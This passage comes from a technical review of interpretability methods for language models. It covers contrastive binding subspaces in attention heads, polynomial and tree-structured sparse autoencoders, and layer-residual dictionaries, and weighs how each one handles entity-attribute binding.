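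They first checked the method on a single attention head trained to find a payload using two hidden variables, which add together like the entity and relation in an additive address. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable when the head had enough room for both. When the head had too little room, it stored the variables in overlapping directions, and the estimates became unreliable.

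The main experiments used Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Each prompt listed nine things in nine boxes, such as jam in box Z, followed by a question about which box held one of them. Lee and colleagues examined attention heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, looking for the order-based and lexical signals that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had described. The order signal usually occupied two or three dimensions and the lexical signal nine or ten.

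To test these subspaces, the researchers exchanged the relevant parts of two boxes' keys:

$$\tilde{k}_1 = k_1 + P(k_2 - k_1), \qquad \tilde{k}_2 = k_2 + P(k_1 - k_2)$$

where $P$ projects onto the order subspace, the lexical subspace or both. Exchanging either part moved some attention from the correct box to the other one, and exchanging both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order subspace also worked for things that the researchers had not asked about when they estimated it, so it is not specific to one word.

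Of these methods, this one comes closest to editing a binding, because the exchange changes how the query matches the boxes and leaves the rest of each key alone. But Lee and colleagues measured attention in individual heads, not whether the model named the other box. Several heads can retrieve the same answer, so moving one head's attention may not change the answer. The scores also include a part that neither subspace explains. In one example, the order signal favored a wrong box, an error that might not have been visible in the final attention weights.

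Nine positions can't have nine perpendicular directions in a three-dimensional order subspace. If the positions lie along a curve, an SAE could still learn a separate latent for each, since a suitable threshold can pick out one point on a circle. If they lie on a line, the middle ones would be as hard to separate as the middle cells of the grid that Dai and colleagues found. The contrastive method finds the whole subspace but doesn't show how to divide it into interpretable parts.

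It also requires the researcher to name the property in advance, as the supervised slots do, a limitation that Lee and colleagues raise. In their toy experiment, the head divided each hidden variable into smaller independent parts, so the property a researcher names may not be the unit the model uses.

### Products of latents

Standard decoders add up directions, so a pair of latents can't contribute anything beyond the sum of its parts. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but add products to the decoder:

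$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2 B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3 \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

$A$ holds the usual dictionary directions, $B$ has a direction for each pair of latents, and $\Gamma$ has one for each triple. The paper's example is "Starbucks". A standard SAE must either give the company its own latent or represent it with the latents for "star" and "coffee", which could also both be active because the two words appear in the same text. With products of latents, "star" and "coffee" can together add a direction for the company.

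All pairs share a small set of interaction directions, typically 64, because a separate direction for every pair would need far too many parameters. The shared directions add about 3% to the size of an SAE for GPT-2. Across four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, the method improved F1 in classification tests by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error.

The products don't solve the Alice and Bob problem. If latents for Alice, Paris, Bob and London are all active at one token, the products for Alice and Paris and for Alice and London are both nonzero. The decoder has no other input, so it gives the same reconstruction whether Alice is paired with Paris or with London, unless the activations already differ. Latents for roles have the same problem, because when "actor", "student", "subject" and "object" are all active, the products pair both nouns with both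 roles.

Products of entity and attribute latents could help when a vector holds only one fact and the model uses a product code. A dictionary of 1,000 such latents could then produce a direction for a pair too rare to have its own latent. The encoder would still have to detect each factor, which is difficult if the model's pair directions have little in common. The 64 shared directions also limit how different the pairs can be.

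As evidence that the products capture composition, Koromilas and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.06 between the learned interaction weights and how often latents occur together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between latents in a standard SAE. This makes it unlikely that the weights just reflect frequent pairs, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. Their steering experiments are better evidence, since adding the interaction directions shifted the model's output toward the combined meaning. However, a compound such as "Starbucks" differs from Alice living in Paris, where the pairing creates no new concept.

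### Hierarchies

Other methods add a hierarchy to the dictionary. In Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, each latent can have a parent, and it fires only if the parent does:

$$z_i^* = z_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\{z_{\text{parent}(i)}^* > 0\}$$

The researchers test whether a parent latent fires whenever its child does and whether the parent's direction helps to reconstruct the child's concept. The second test is needed because unrelated latents can pass the first. For example, one latent for times of day and weekdays fired weakly on words such as "Republican", so it looked like the parent of a political latent. In GPT-2, their SAE learned more pairs that passed both tests than earlier designs did, and it reduced absorption about as well as the best of them, but many of its latents never fired.

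The hierarchy represents "is a kind of" rather than "is bound to". A labrador is a dog in every context, but Alice's city depends on the prompt. If "Paris" were a child of "Alice", it could not fire for Bob unless Alice was also present. A conjunctive latent for Alice-with-Paris fits a hierarchy better because it implies both Alice and Paris, but a tree allows it only one parent. If that parent were "Alice", the conjunctive latent could no longer stop the "Alice" latent from firing, though it could still absorb "Paris".

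### Differences between vectors

Wattenberg and Viégas proposed dictionaries of token differences, but there seem to be no published results from them, so it is unclear whether such a dictionary would find relations. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, most of which are not directly related, so the choice of pairs could determine what the dictionary learns.

*ReSAE* (2026) uses differences between layers instead, always at the same token. It fits a linear map that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one and trains an SAE on the remainder:

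$$r^{(\ell_{m+1})} = h^{(\ell_{m+1})} - \big(A_m h^{(\ell_m)} + c_m\big)$$

Each SAE is meant to represent only the information that is new at its layer, so that edits at several layers don't compound each other's errors.

This could also make bindings easier to find. If information about Alice reaches the "Paris" token between the two chosen layers, the remainder would contain that information and much less about the city, which would otherwise account for most of the variance. A binding marker too weak to get a latent in an ordinary SAE might get one here. But the linear map could also remove the marker if the earlier activation already predicts it. Researchers could test this by training the SAE on layers before and after the marker arrives, then swapping the resulting latents between "Paris" and "London".
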